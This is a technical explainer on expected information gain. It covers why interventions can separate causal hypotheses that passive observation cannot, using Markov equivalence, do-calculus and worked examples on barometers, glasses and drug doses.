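# Why expected information gain favors interventions over passive observation

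## What is expected information gain, and how does intervening differ from observing?

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an agent expects an action to reduce its uncertainty. The idea comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing experiments when each one takes time or money. It applies to decisions such as where to put a sensor, when to take a measurement, or how large a dose to test. Artificial intelligence researchers use the same quantity to direct agents through unfamiliar environments.

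An agent can learn about a system by observing it or by intervening in it. Passive observation means recording the system's variables without setting any of them, as when an astronomer logs the brightness of a star. Intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value and then observing the rest of the system, as when a biologist switches off a gene and measures what happens in the cell. An agent that cares only about what it expects to learn will often intervene. Explaining why requires a measure of learning and a formal definition of setting a variable.

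### Lindley's measure

The agent begins with a set of hypotheses about the system, its hypothesis class, and gives each hypothesis θ a probability p(θ). These probabilities form its prior. Each hypothesis also implies a probability p(o | θ, a) for every outcome o that might follow an action a. If the agent averages these forecasts over its hypotheses, weighting each by its probability, it gets its own overall forecast p(o | a), the predictive distribution. Once the outcome arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

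p(θ | o, a) = p(θ) × p(o | θ, a) / p(o | a)

A hypothesis gains probability if the outcome was more likely under it than under the agent's overall forecast, and loses probability if the outcome was less likely.

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out these beliefs are. It is defined as H(Θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), where Θ is the unknown true hypothesis. Entropy is 0 bits when the agent is certain, 1 bit when it splits its belief evenly between two hypotheses, and 2 bits when it splits its belief evenly among four.

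Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took his starting point from Claude Shannon's work on information and used it to compare experiments. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world, with no decision waiting on the result. The experimenter cannot know the outcome in advance, so the measure averages over outcomes, and the weights in that average come from the predictive distribution. Written as an expected fall in entropy, the measure is

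EIG(a) = H(Θ) − Σₒ p(o | a) × H(Θ | o, a)

where H(Θ | o, a) is the entropy of the posterior after outcome o. The same number has two other standard forms. One is the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior:

EIG(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) × D( p(θ | o, a) ‖ p(θ) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q ‖ p) = Σ q log₂(q/p), which counts the extra bits needed on average to encode draws from q with a code built for p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive when they differ. The remaining form is the mutual information between hypothesis and outcome:

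EIG(a) = Σ p(θ, o | a) × log₂( p(θ, o | a) / ( p(θ) p(o | a) ) )

Mutual information measures how far two quantities are from being independent. If the hypothesis and outcome are independent, their joint probability equals the product in the denominator, so the logarithm is zero everywhere and we learn nothing about the hypothesis from the action.

The three forms agree because, under Bayes' rule, averaging the agent's possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the outcome that would produce it, gives back the prior. The agent can therefore write the entropy of the prior as an average over outcomes too. The logarithms in the two entropies then combine into log₂( p(θ | o, a) / p(θ) ), whose average is the expected divergence. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio by p(o | a) gives the mutual information. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*,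 carry out this last step for an agent that acts and observes in turn, and conclude that the expected gain of an action is the mutual information between the unknown environment and the observation that will follow.

To illustrate the agreement, suppose a coin is either fair, with probability 0.8, or two-headed, with probability 0.2. The agent's entropy over these two possibilities is 0.722 bits, and it is considering a single toss.

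| Outcome | Probability | Belief in two heads afterwards | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence from prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | 0.333 | −0.196 | 0.070 |
| Tails | 0.4 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.322 |
| Weighted average | | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.171 |

The toss has an expected information gain of 0.171 bits, and calculating it as mutual information gives the same figure. The agent's uncertainty about the outcome is 0.971 bits, and knowing which coin it held would reduce this by 0.171 bits on average. The other 0.8 bits are noise, variation that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis.

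In the row for heads, the agent ends up less certain than before, because the evidence pulls it away from a hypothesis it had favored. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, that an observation lowers entropy on average but not necessarily for every outcome. The divergence is never negative for any outcome, because any change in the agent's beliefs counts as learning, whichever direction it goes. The average divergence equals the average reduction in entropy, so the expected gain is never negative either. It is zero only if the outcome is independent of the hypothesis.

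*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to read expected information gain. The inferential reading is how far the outcome is expected to move beliefs about the hypothesis, and the predictive reading is how much of the variation in outcomes the hypothesis explains. The two are numerically equal because mutual information is symmetric. The predictive reading is often more convenient for comparing actions, since it requires only the outcomes each hypothesis predicts.

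Statisticians use several measures of spread, so the choice of entropy, with its logarithm, needs a justification. Lindley did not derive his choice from decision theory. Huan and colleagues credit the decision-theoretic justification to Bernardo, who in 1979 treated reporting a probability distribution as a decision that earns a score. If the score has to reward honest reporting and can depend only on the probability that the report gave to the truth, it has to be logarithmic. The expected improvement in the score from running the experiment is then Lindley's measure.

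The justification depends on the agent's own model, which supplies every term in the formula, including the weights on outcomes that have not happened yet. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model may favor experiments that it expects to be highly informative but that turn out to be much less so. A model can also be too coarse to capture what the agent wants to know. Sun and colleagues give the example of a numerical parameter that affects the agent's forecasts only through its sign. However long the agent experiments, it will learn only whether the parameter is positive or negative.

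### Causal graphs and what it means to set a variable

So far, an action has been only a label on a set of forecasts. To distinguish observing from intervening, the hypotheses have to describe causes. They usually do this with a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means X directly causes Y. Each variable has its own mechanism, a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying these mechanisms together gives the probability of any complete set of readings.

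Air pressure affects both the needle of a barometer and whether a storm follows. In a causal diagram of these three variables, arrows run from pressure to the needle and from pressure to the storm, but no arrow joins the needle to the storm. Suppose pressure is low on 30% of days. The needle reads low on 95% of low-pressure days and on 5% of other days, and a storm follows 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at about 55%, against 25% on an average day, because the reading is good evidence of low pressure.

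Suppose someone pushes the needle down with a finger. The reading is low, as before, but the chance of a storm is still 25%. We write this intervention as do(needle = low), or in general do(X=x). To work out its consequences, we erase every arrow that points into X, fix X at x, and leave every other mechanism unchanged. This removes the arrow from pressure to needle, so the reading gives no information about pressure. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) gives the same rule as a formula that drops the mechanism of the variable the experimenter set and multiplies the remaining ones. Arrows out of X remain, so an intervention can reveal X's effects. For example, if the experimenter had changed the air pressure itself, in a sealed chamber, the needle would have moved.

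Murphy, in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure*, applied this rule to an agent that does not know the graph and wants to learn it. The hypotheses are then whole graphs, and there are many of them. Two variables allow 3 graphs, three allow 25, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. An agent with no opinion about three variables therefore starts with log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits of uncertainty. Murphy's learner takes each available intervention in turn, cuts the arrows in every candidate graph accordingly, and works out what each cut graph forecasts. It then picks the intervention with the greatest expected information gain about the graph. (Murphy assumes that the learner can see every variable. Hidden causes call for heavier machinery.)

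Murphy's rule, which he takes from earlier work of 1999, is to leave the estimate for a variable unchanged on any run in which the experimenter forced it, because a forced value gives no evidence of how often that value arises naturally. Suppose an observer finds the barometer low on three of ten mornings, then holds the needle down for ten more. Counting all twenty mornings would give thirteen low readings, a rate of 65%, but ten of those readings were forced, so this is not a sensible estimate of how often the needle drops by itself. The ten forced mornings still count toward every other estimate, such as how often storms follow low pressure, since forcing the needle did not disturb those mechanisms.

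Under Bayes' rule, the learner compares two graphs by how probable the data are under each. On a run with X forced to x, X=x has probability one under every graph in the class, so that factor cancels and only the other variables can favor one graph over another. By forcing X, the experimenter therefore gives up whatever an undisturbed reading of X would have shown about its causes.

There are also more possible interventions than observations. An experimenter chooses both which variable to set and what value to give it, so each pair of a variable and a value is effectively a separate action with its own expected information gain. *Interventions, Where and How?* includes both choices in the design, using a drug and its dosage as the example. Earlier methods often fixed the value in advance, for instance at zero. That can waste an experiment, because two hypotheses may predict the same result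 for a small dose but different results for a large one.

### Why choosing an action is not evidence

Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent's choice of action is not itself evidence about the environment. If h is the history so far and a is the action, then p(θ | h, a) = p(θ | h), so the agent updates its belief only when it sees the outcome. The agent chose the action based on what it already knew, so it should learn little or nothing about the environment from the choice itself.

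Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what goes wrong without the assumption. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. An expert who knows where it is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. An observer can therefore infer where the prize is from the box the expert chooses. Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own pick as the same kind of evidence as the expert's, it concludes that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as sure of box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

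The do-operation corrects this error. In the records, an arrow runs from the prize's location to the expert's choice. That arrow is absent when the model chooses without information about the location, so the model should compute with do(open box 1), which leaves the probability at one half for each box. Without this correction, the model counts 1 bit of information from choosing and expects none from looking inside, because it already assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. With the correct calculation, choosing yields 0 bits and looking inside yields 1.

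The same reasoning appears in earlier work on adaptive control. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) describes a statistician who draws a simulated data point from her own model. She would never use that number to update the model, because it reflects only what the model already contained. But if she gives the number to the source of the data and the source responds to it, the response is evidence. An agent likewise learns from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

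Ortega and colleagues point out an exception. If choosing box 1 caused the prize to be there, then do(open box 1) would rightly make the model certain of where the prize is. Sun and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the unknown Θ depend only on the environment. Huan and colleagues state a matching convention in experimental design, that the prior does not depend on the design. Without this convention, an agent could appear to learn something just by making plans.

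### Knowledge-seeking agents and the weak result

In most experimental design, expected information gain serves a person who has some further use for the knowledge, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent's only goal is to gain information about its environment. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed such an agent as a midpoint between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that weighs computable explanations of the data and takes no actions. AIXI, an incomputable agent due to Marcus Hutter, acts to maximize a reward that a teacher has to supply. Orseau's agent also acts, but it needs no teacher because its aim is to explore its world entirely. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, class knowledge seeking among the "intrinsic motivations", objectives that can drive behavior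 without any goal from outside. They also separate three parts that most such agents share: a way of updating beliefs about the consequences of actions, an objective that scores those consequences, and a rule for choosing actions based on the scores. An agent that takes the action with the highest expected information gain is a knowledge-seeking agent in the sense that matters for comparing interventions with observation.

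Give this agent a list of actions that includes waiting and watching. Whatever else is on the list, the best action on it satisfies

max over a of EIG(a) ≥ EIG(wait)

since waiting is one of the candidates for the maximum. Adding interventions to the list can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, and cannot lower it. Sun and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. The gain from the best single action is at least the average gain under any policy for picking actions, and "always wait" is one such policy. Working backwards from the last step, they extend the inequality to any fixed number of steps.

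The result holds for any prior and any hypothesis class, and it does not depend on causal graphs. It does require that the agent value only information. Murphy likewise assumes that all actions cost the same. If experiments cost more than observation, an agent might reasonably prefer to observe. The inequality also compares expectations under the agent's own model, so it does not guarantee that the chosen action will in fact teach the agent more.

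But the inequality holds only because the best action on a list is at least as informative as any other action on it, whether an observation or an intervention, so it does not show that intervening is better than observing. For an agent that wants to know where the prize is, waiting outside the closed boxes yields 0 bits and opening one yields 1. If the agent instead wants to know how reliably the barometer's needle follows the air pressure, holding the needle down yields 0 bits, by Murphy's rule, while watching it for a morning yields some information, so the agent should observe rather than intervene.

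Expected information gain strictly favors intervening only when the outcome of some intervention do(X=x) depends more strongly on which hypothesis is true than anything the agent could observe passively. Having more actions to choose from is not enough. The clearest case is when passive observation has zero expected information gain. This can happen when the hypotheses are Markov equivalent causal graphs, which imply the same conditional independencies in passive data but differ about what an intervention would do.

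## Why can an intervention separate causal hypotheses that observation cannot?

Observation can separate two causal hypotheses only if they predict different readings, and different causal graphs can predict the same ones. In the barometer example, the true graph has air pressure affecting both the needle and the storm. An agent that has years of records of all three variables but knows no meteorology might also consider a graph in which the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm, and another in which the storm drives the pressure and the pressure drives the needle. With suitable mechanisms, all three graphs fit the existing records equally well, and they will fit next year's equally well.

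### Markov equivalence

Write a for the needle's reading, b for the air pressure and c for the storm. Each graph multiplies its own mechanisms to get the probability of a day's readings:

- needle → pressure → storm: p(a) × p(b | a) × p(c | b)
- needle ← pressure → storm: p(b) × p(a | b) × p(c | b)
- needle ← pressure ← storm: p(c) × p(b | c) × p(a | b)

The top two products always agree because p(a) × p(b | a) and p(b) × p(a | b) both equal p(a, b). The same step applied to b and c shows that the bottom product agrees with them. Verma and Pearl (1990) use these three graphs as the opening example in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. They call two graphs equivalent if each can produce, with some choice of mechanisms, any probabilities that the other can.

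The middle graph is a fork and the other two are chains. All three imply that the needle and the storm vary together, and that they become independent once the agent knows the pressure. In a collider, two arrows meet at the same variable, and the two causes are independent until the agent knows that variable. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty. Across all cars the two faults are unrelated, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. An observer can see this pattern in the data and infer the directions of the two arrows without intervening.

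Verma and Pearl prove that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. When the two causes are linked, they vary together, so the independence that would reveal the collider is missing. So if three variables are all linked to each other, the six possible graphs, one for each causal order, are all equivalent.

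An agent with enough observational data can usually find the equivalence class. It can fail if two causal effects happen to cancel exactly, leaving an independence that the graph does not imply. Verma and Pearl cite a result by Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such coincidences have probability zero. More observational data cannot distinguish between graphs within the class. Murphy notes that this doesn't matter to an agent that only wants to predict future observations, since every graph in the class predicts them equally well. But the graphs make different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened.

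### Two variables, worked in full

In the smallest example, two variables X and Y are each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and they agree with probability 0.9. An agent knows these probabilities and gives equal probability to "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the agent only watches X and Y. If X causes Y, the probability that both are 1 is p(X=1) × p(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If Y causes X, it is p(Y=1) × p(X=1 | Y=1), which is also 0.45. The two hypotheses also agree on the other outcomes, with probability 0.45 that X and Y are both 0 and 0.05 for each of the two cases where they differ. Every observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves each at one half. The expected information gain from watching is therefore 0 bits, no matter how many observations the agent makes.

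Now suppose the agent sets X to 1. If X causes Y, the mechanism that produces Y is still in place, so Y will be 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, the intervention erases the only arrow in the graph, so Y will be 1 with its usual probability of 0.5. Averaging the two forecasts gives a predictive distribution of 0.7 for Y=1 and 0.3 for Y=0.

| Outcome of do(X=1) | Probability if X causes Y | Probability if Y causes X | Predictive probability | Belief in "X causes Y" afterwards | Entropy afterwards (bits) |
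|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y=1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.940 |
| Y=0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.650 |

The belief after Y=1 is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7, and the belief after Y=0 is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.3. On average, 0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650 = 0.853 bits of entropy remain, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.853 = 0.147 bits. The predictive reading gives the same answer. The agent's uncertainty about Y is 0.881 bits, and knowing the direction would reduce it to an average of 0.734 bits, a difference of 0.147 bits.

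By symmetry, setting X to 0 or setting Y to either value has the same expected gain as setting X to 1. The expected gain from do(X=1) is 0.268 bits after two runs and about 0.76 bits after ten, and it approaches 1 bit with more runs. The gain depends strongly on how often X and Y agree. A single run would yield only 0.007 bits if they agreed with probability 0.6, and 0.311 bits if they always agreed.

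### What makes one intervention more informative than another

In the two-variable case, do(X=x) tests whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If X causes Y, Y follows p(y | x), just as it does when X takes the value x naturally. If Y causes X, setting X does not affect Y, which still follows p(y). The intervention reveals nothing about direction if these two distributions are the same, and it reveals more the further apart they are.

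Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, turns this into a formula. His measure of gain is the expected shift in log-odds toward whichever direction is true:

Δ = ½ × Σ over y of [p(y | x) − p(y)] × log₂( p(y | x) / p(y) )

The logarithm is the amount by which outcome y shifts the log-odds toward "X causes Y". The agent counts that shift as a gain if X does cause Y and as a loss if it does not, which is where the subtraction in the bracket comes from. (Herlau's formula for the gain that the agent expects in advance drops the factor of ½. That doubles every score and leaves the ranking of interventions unchanged.)

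Herlau's measure differs from the mutual information that defines expected information gain here. In the worked example, it gives 0.634 bits, compared with 0.147 for mutual information. Log-odds have no upper limit, whereas an agent choosing between two hypotheses can lose at most 1 bit of entropy. Moving from 99% to 99.9% confidence adds about 3.3 bits of log-odds but removes only 0.07 bits of entropy. An intervention that is worthless by one measure is worthless by the other, but Herlau's gives much more weight to rare outcomes that would settle which hypothesis is true.

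One of his examples shows why the choice of value matters as well as the choice of variable. X and Y each have four possible values. The pair X=1, Y=1 has probability 0.9, and the other fifteen pairs share the rest equally. If X is set to 1, the probability of Y=1 is 0.978 if X causes Y and 0.92 if it does not. These are so close that the mutual information is only 0.013 bits. If X is set to 2, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.92, and the mutual information is 0.372 bits. Setting X to the value it nearly always takes reveals little, because nearly all the cases in Y's usual distribution already have that value.

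Herlau also considers an agent that has to estimate the probabilities from N earlier observations. The agent adds α imaginary observations to every cell of its table of counts, which keeps any estimate from being zero. Suppose both variables have two equally common values that agree with probability ρ, and the observations match these proportions exactly. The gain is then

Δ = ½ × (ρ − ½) × log₂( (Nρ + 2α) / (N(1 − ρ) + 2α) )

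When the link is deterministic (ρ = 1), this becomes ¼ × log₂(1 + N/2α), which grows with the logarithm of N. Herlau concludes that the more an agent knows about a system, the more it can gain from a single intervention. But this growth is unlimited only if the link has no exceptions. Otherwise the formula levels off, as these figures for α = 2 show.

| Earlier observations | Herlau's gain, ρ = 0.9 | Herlau's gain, ρ = 1 | Mutual information, ρ = 1 |
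|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 1.99 | 0.30 |
| Limit | 0.63 | none | 0.31 |

The growth comes from a single outcome, Y=0 after do(X=1). After 1,000 observations without an exception, the agent estimates that this outcome has a probability of about 0.4% if X causes Y and 50% if Y causes X. Seeing it would therefore shift the odds against "X causes Y" by a factor of 126, and that factor keeps rising with N. Mutual information levels off at 0.31 bits because further increases in the agent's certainty add less and less to it.

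The top row matters for both measures. An agent with no data expects Y to behave the same way whether or not X affects it, so it expects to learn nothing from its first intervention. Observation did not reveal the causal direction, but it gave the agent the predictions that the intervention tests.

Herlau checked the ranking on 100,000 random problems with eight values per variable. Choosing the intervention with the highest expected gain produced about twice as much evidence for the true direction as choosing at random. In a companion paper, *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022), he used real cause-and-effect pairs. Starting from 100 observations, his method needed about 16 interventions on average to find the direction, while random choice needed about 28.

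### Splitting uncertainty into class and member

With more variables, the agent may be unsure of the equivalence class as well as the directions inside it. Let C be the class of the true graph and M its identity within that class. The agent's entropy then splits into two parts:

H(Θ) = H(C) + H(M | C)

The information in any observational record D splits the same way, into what D reveals about the class and what it reveals about the member once the class is known:

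I(Θ; D) = I(C; D) + I(M; D | C)

If every record has the same probability under all members of a class, the last term is zero. Observation can then provide at most H(C) bits, however long it continues, and only interventions can provide the remaining H(M | C) bits.

This requires the agent to know each graph's mechanisms and to assume nothing further about them. If it has to estimate them, it needs a prior over them, and some priors make observation informative about causal direction. Some restrictions on the form of the mechanisms have the same effect, such as linear relations with non-Gaussian noise (Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2019, *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*).

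The 25 graphs on three variables show how large the two parts can be.

| Links in the graph | Number of classes | Graphs in each class | Entropy within each class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two, forming a collider | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two, forming a chain or fork | 3 | 3 | 1.585 |
| Three | 1 | 6 | 2.585 |

An agent that considers all 25 graphs equally likely starts with 4.64 bits of uncertainty. The average entropy within a class, weighted by the number of graphs in it, is (6 × 1 + 9 × 1.585 + 6 × 2.585) / 25 = 1.43 bits. Unlimited observation can remove the other 3.21 bits, but not these 1.43 bits, which concern only the directions of the edges.

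Interventions can also miss things that observation picks up. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes of Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) adds a third hypothesis to the two-variable case, that X and Y have no link. If an experimenter only ever sets X, Y does not respond to X either when Y causes X or when there is no link, so no number of runs can separate those two hypotheses. Observation separates them easily but cannot tell X → Y from Y → X. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, identifying the true one takes 1.585 bits, and unlimited observation yields 0.918 of them, as does unlimited setting of X. Combining the two yields all 1.585 bits. Setting X in some runs and Y in others does too, because the experimenter then leaves each variable unset in at least some of the data.

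### When an intervention reveals nothing

Hauser and Bühlmann define an interventional equivalence class as a set of graphs that a given collection of experiments cannot distinguish, where passive observation counts as an experiment with no targets. They prove that an experiment cannot separate two graphs in the same Markov equivalence class if the same pairs of variables remain linked in both graphs after erasing the arrows into the experiment's target variables.

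For an experiment with one target, this means that do(X) separates two members of a class only if they differ in the direction of a link that touches X. Suppose the agent knows that the barometer's graph is the fork or one of the two chains, and gives each a probability of one third. If the agent sets the air pressure, each graph predicts a different response. In the fork, both the needle and the storm respond. In the chain that starts from the needle, only the storm responds, and in the chain that starts from the storm, only the needle does. With enough runs, the agent gains all 1.585 bits.

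If the agent sets the needle instead, the pressure responds only in the chain that starts from the needle. In the other two graphs, the needle loses its incoming arrow and the link between pressure and storm remains. Repeating this experiment can therefore yield at most 0.918 bits in total. With the probabilities given earlier, a single run of do(pressure = low) yields about 0.41 bits, and one of do(needle = low) about 0.25.

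*Active Learning of Causal Networks with Intervention Experiments and Optimal Designs* (He and Geng, 2008) gives a larger example, with five variables and a class of 12 graphs. The linked pairs are V1–V2, V1–V3, V2–V3, V2–V4, V3–V4 and V4–V5, and observation cannot determine the direction of any link. The paper shows that setting V1 splits the 12 graphs into groups of 8, 2, 1 and 1. The other rows of this table come from sorting the same 12 graphs by the arrows at each variable. The gains are calculated with equal belief in all 12 graphs and unlimited runs.

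| Variable set | Sizes of the groups | Gain (bits, out of 3.58) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 1.42 |
| V2 or V3 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2.46 |
| V4 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.96 |
| V5 | 10, 2 | 0.65 |

V2 and V3 are the best variables to set because each has three links, and the possible directions of those links divide the graphs fairly evenly. V4 also has three links, but in half of the graphs they point the same way. Setting V1 also reveals the directions of some links that do not involve V1, because the opposite directions would create a cycle or a collider that the observations have already ruled out.

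At the other extreme, if the surviving graphs all agree about the arrows at X, then do(X) cannot separate them. This happens when X has no links and also, as Cho, Berger and Peng (2016) point out in *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning*, when X has no effects in any surviving graph. For instance, disabling a car's starter will never show anything about its battery or its fuel tank. Setting every variable at once is equally useless, because it leaves nothing to observe. Intervening on a well-chosen variable can also fail, if the variable is set to a value x for which p(y | x) happens to equal p(y). Once the agent knows the class, it learns no more from any of these experiments than from passive observation.

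### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many different experiments it takes to recover the whole graph, starting with no knowledge of its structure. They assume that the graph has no cycles, that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, and that each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent of which. An experiment may randomize several variables at once, each independently of the others.

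The argument considers one pair of variables, A and B, at a time. An experimenter who randomizes A but not B can conclude that A directly causes B if B depends on A no matter which other variables the analysis holds constant. Otherwise, either B causes A or the two have no direct link. Randomizing neither shows whether a direct link exists, but in the worst case not its direction. Randomizing both shows nothing about the pair. The experimenter can therefore determine whether A and B are directly linked, and in which direction, by randomizing A but not B in one experiment and B but not A in another, or by randomizing exactly one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

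With no limit on the number of targets, ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1 experiments (the brackets mean rounding down) are always enough for N variables, and in the worst case they are necessary. *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2013) connects this result to older work in combinatorics and gives explicit designs. Here is its design for seven variables.

| Experiment | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V7 |
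|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | set | | set | | set | |
| 2 | | | set | set | | | set |
| 3 | | | | | set | set | set |

Each variable has a different pattern down its column, so for every pair, at least one experiment sets one variable and leaves the other free. Three experiments allow eight patterns, and the unused one sets the variable in every experiment. An eighth variable would have to take that pattern, and the experimenter could then never tell an arrow into that variable from no link at all. Eight variables therefore need a fourth experiment, which can be passive observation. The same is true whenever N is a power of two. For other values of N, the bound does not require a purely passive experiment, because every variable is already left free in at least one experiment.

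If each experiment can set only one variable, the requirement rises to N − 1 experiments for any N above two. Eberhardt and colleagues report that choosing each experiment based on earlier results cannot reduce this worst-case number. Two variables require two experiments, because setting X alone cannot distinguish Y → X from no link. With 100 variables, the requirement is 99 experiments if each sets one variable, but 7 if each can set any number of them.

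Real experiments often fall between these cases. When each experiment can target at most k of the N variables, with k below N/2, Eberhardt and colleagues give (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k as a sufficient number of experiments. That many are not always necessary in the worst case, contrary to their claim. With 16 variables and at most four targets per experiment, the formula gives seven experiments, but a later construction by Hyttinen and colleagues needs only six.

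All of these bounds describe the worst case, in which every pair of variables is linked and the experimenter happens to choose targets in an unlucky order. Hyttinen and colleagues describe a three-variable chain in which randomizing the first variable identifies the entire graph in one experiment. The same experiment would not be enough if the chain ran in the opposite direction. An agent that maximizes expected information gain optimizes for the average across its hypotheses, so it may finish in far fewer experiments than the worst-case bound.

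Each experiment here also consists of as many runs as it takes to detect every dependence without error. If every pair of the 100 variables is linked, the equivalence class contains one graph for every causal order, or about 525 bits of uncertainty. Seven experiments can remove all of it only because each includes that many runs, so Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as combinatorial rather than statistical. In the two-variable example, a single run was worth 0.147 bits, and an agent that can make only a limited number of runs has to consider how informative each one will be.

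## Why do actions with uncertain outcomes score highly?

An action can teach an agent something only if the agent is unsure how it will turn out. If every hypothesis predicts the same outcome with certainty, seeing that outcome doesn't change the agent's beliefs. An outcome can be uncertain because the hypotheses make different predictions or because each hypothesis predicts some randomness, but only the differences between predictions contribute to expected information gain.

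### Separating disagreement from noise

In the mutual information formula, p(θ, o | a) equals p(θ) × p(o | θ, a), so p(θ) cancels from the ratio and leaves

EIG(a) = Σ p(θ, o | a) × log₂( p(o | θ, a) / p(o | a) )

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms. Averaging each one separately gives

EIG(a) = H(O | a) − Σ p(θ) × H(O | θ, a)

H(O | a) is the entropy of the predictive distribution and measures all of the agent's uncertainty about the outcome. H(O | θ, a) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ to be true. The sum averages this remaining entropy, or noise, over the hypotheses.

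Suppose an agent has a drinking glass that is equally likely to be ordinary or toughened, and wants to know which. It can leave the glass alone, drop it from one of two heights, or toss a fair coin.

| Action | Outcome | Probability if ordinary | Probability if toughened | Outcome entropy (bits) | Average noise (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it on the table | Breaks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
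| Drop it from 1 meter | Breaks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Drop it from 10 meters | Breaks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The short drop and the coin toss are equally hard to predict, but knowing the type of glass would help predict only the short drop. The long drop is the most violent action on the list, but we would learn no more from it than from leaving the glass alone.

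The average noise is never negative, so the gain from an action with finitely many possible outcomes cannot exceed the entropy of its outcome. An action can therefore score highly only if its outcome is uncertain. An uncertain outcome does not guarantee a high score, though, as the coin shows.

Aslanides (2016) derives another form of the same quantity in *AIXIJS*, a thesis on simulated knowledge-seeking agents. The expected gain is the average divergence of each hypothesis's forecast from the agent's overall forecast, weighted by the agent's belief in each hypothesis. For the short drop, both hypotheses' forecasts diverge by 0.531 bits from the overall forecast of one half. If all the hypotheses' forecasts were the same, every divergence would be zero, however uncertain the outcome was.

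*Interventions, Where and How?* uses the entropy form. It draws candidate causal models from the agent's current beliefs and simulates an intervention in each. It then compares the outcome's uncertainty across all the models with its average uncertainty within a single model.

### A linear dose example

The split also explains why large interventions can be so informative. Let x be how far a drug's dose departs from its usual level, and let y be how far a patient's response departs from its usual level. The agent knows that

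y = θx + noise

but does not know θ, the effect of one unit of the drug. Its prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

At dose x, uncertainty about θ contributes x² to the variance of the predicted response, and noise contributes 1. The entropy of a normal distribution with variance v is ½ log₂(2πe × v). The agent's total uncertainty about the response is therefore ½ log₂(2πe × (1 + x²)), and ½ log₂(2πe) would remain if it knew θ. Subtracting gives

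EIG(x) = ½ log₂(1 + x²)

| Dose x | Variance of predicted response | Gain (bits) | Standard deviation of θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 101 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 10,001 | 6.6 | 0.01 |

At the usual dose, the response is pure noise. At a dose of 100, an error of 0.01 in θ shifts the response by about as much as the noise typically does, so a single measurement determines θ to about that precision. For large doses, each tenfold increase adds about 3.3 bits to the expected information gain. If θ has variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², the gain at dose x is ½ log₂(1 + x²τ²/σ²), which depends only on the ratio of the variance due to disagreement, x²τ², to the variance due to noise.

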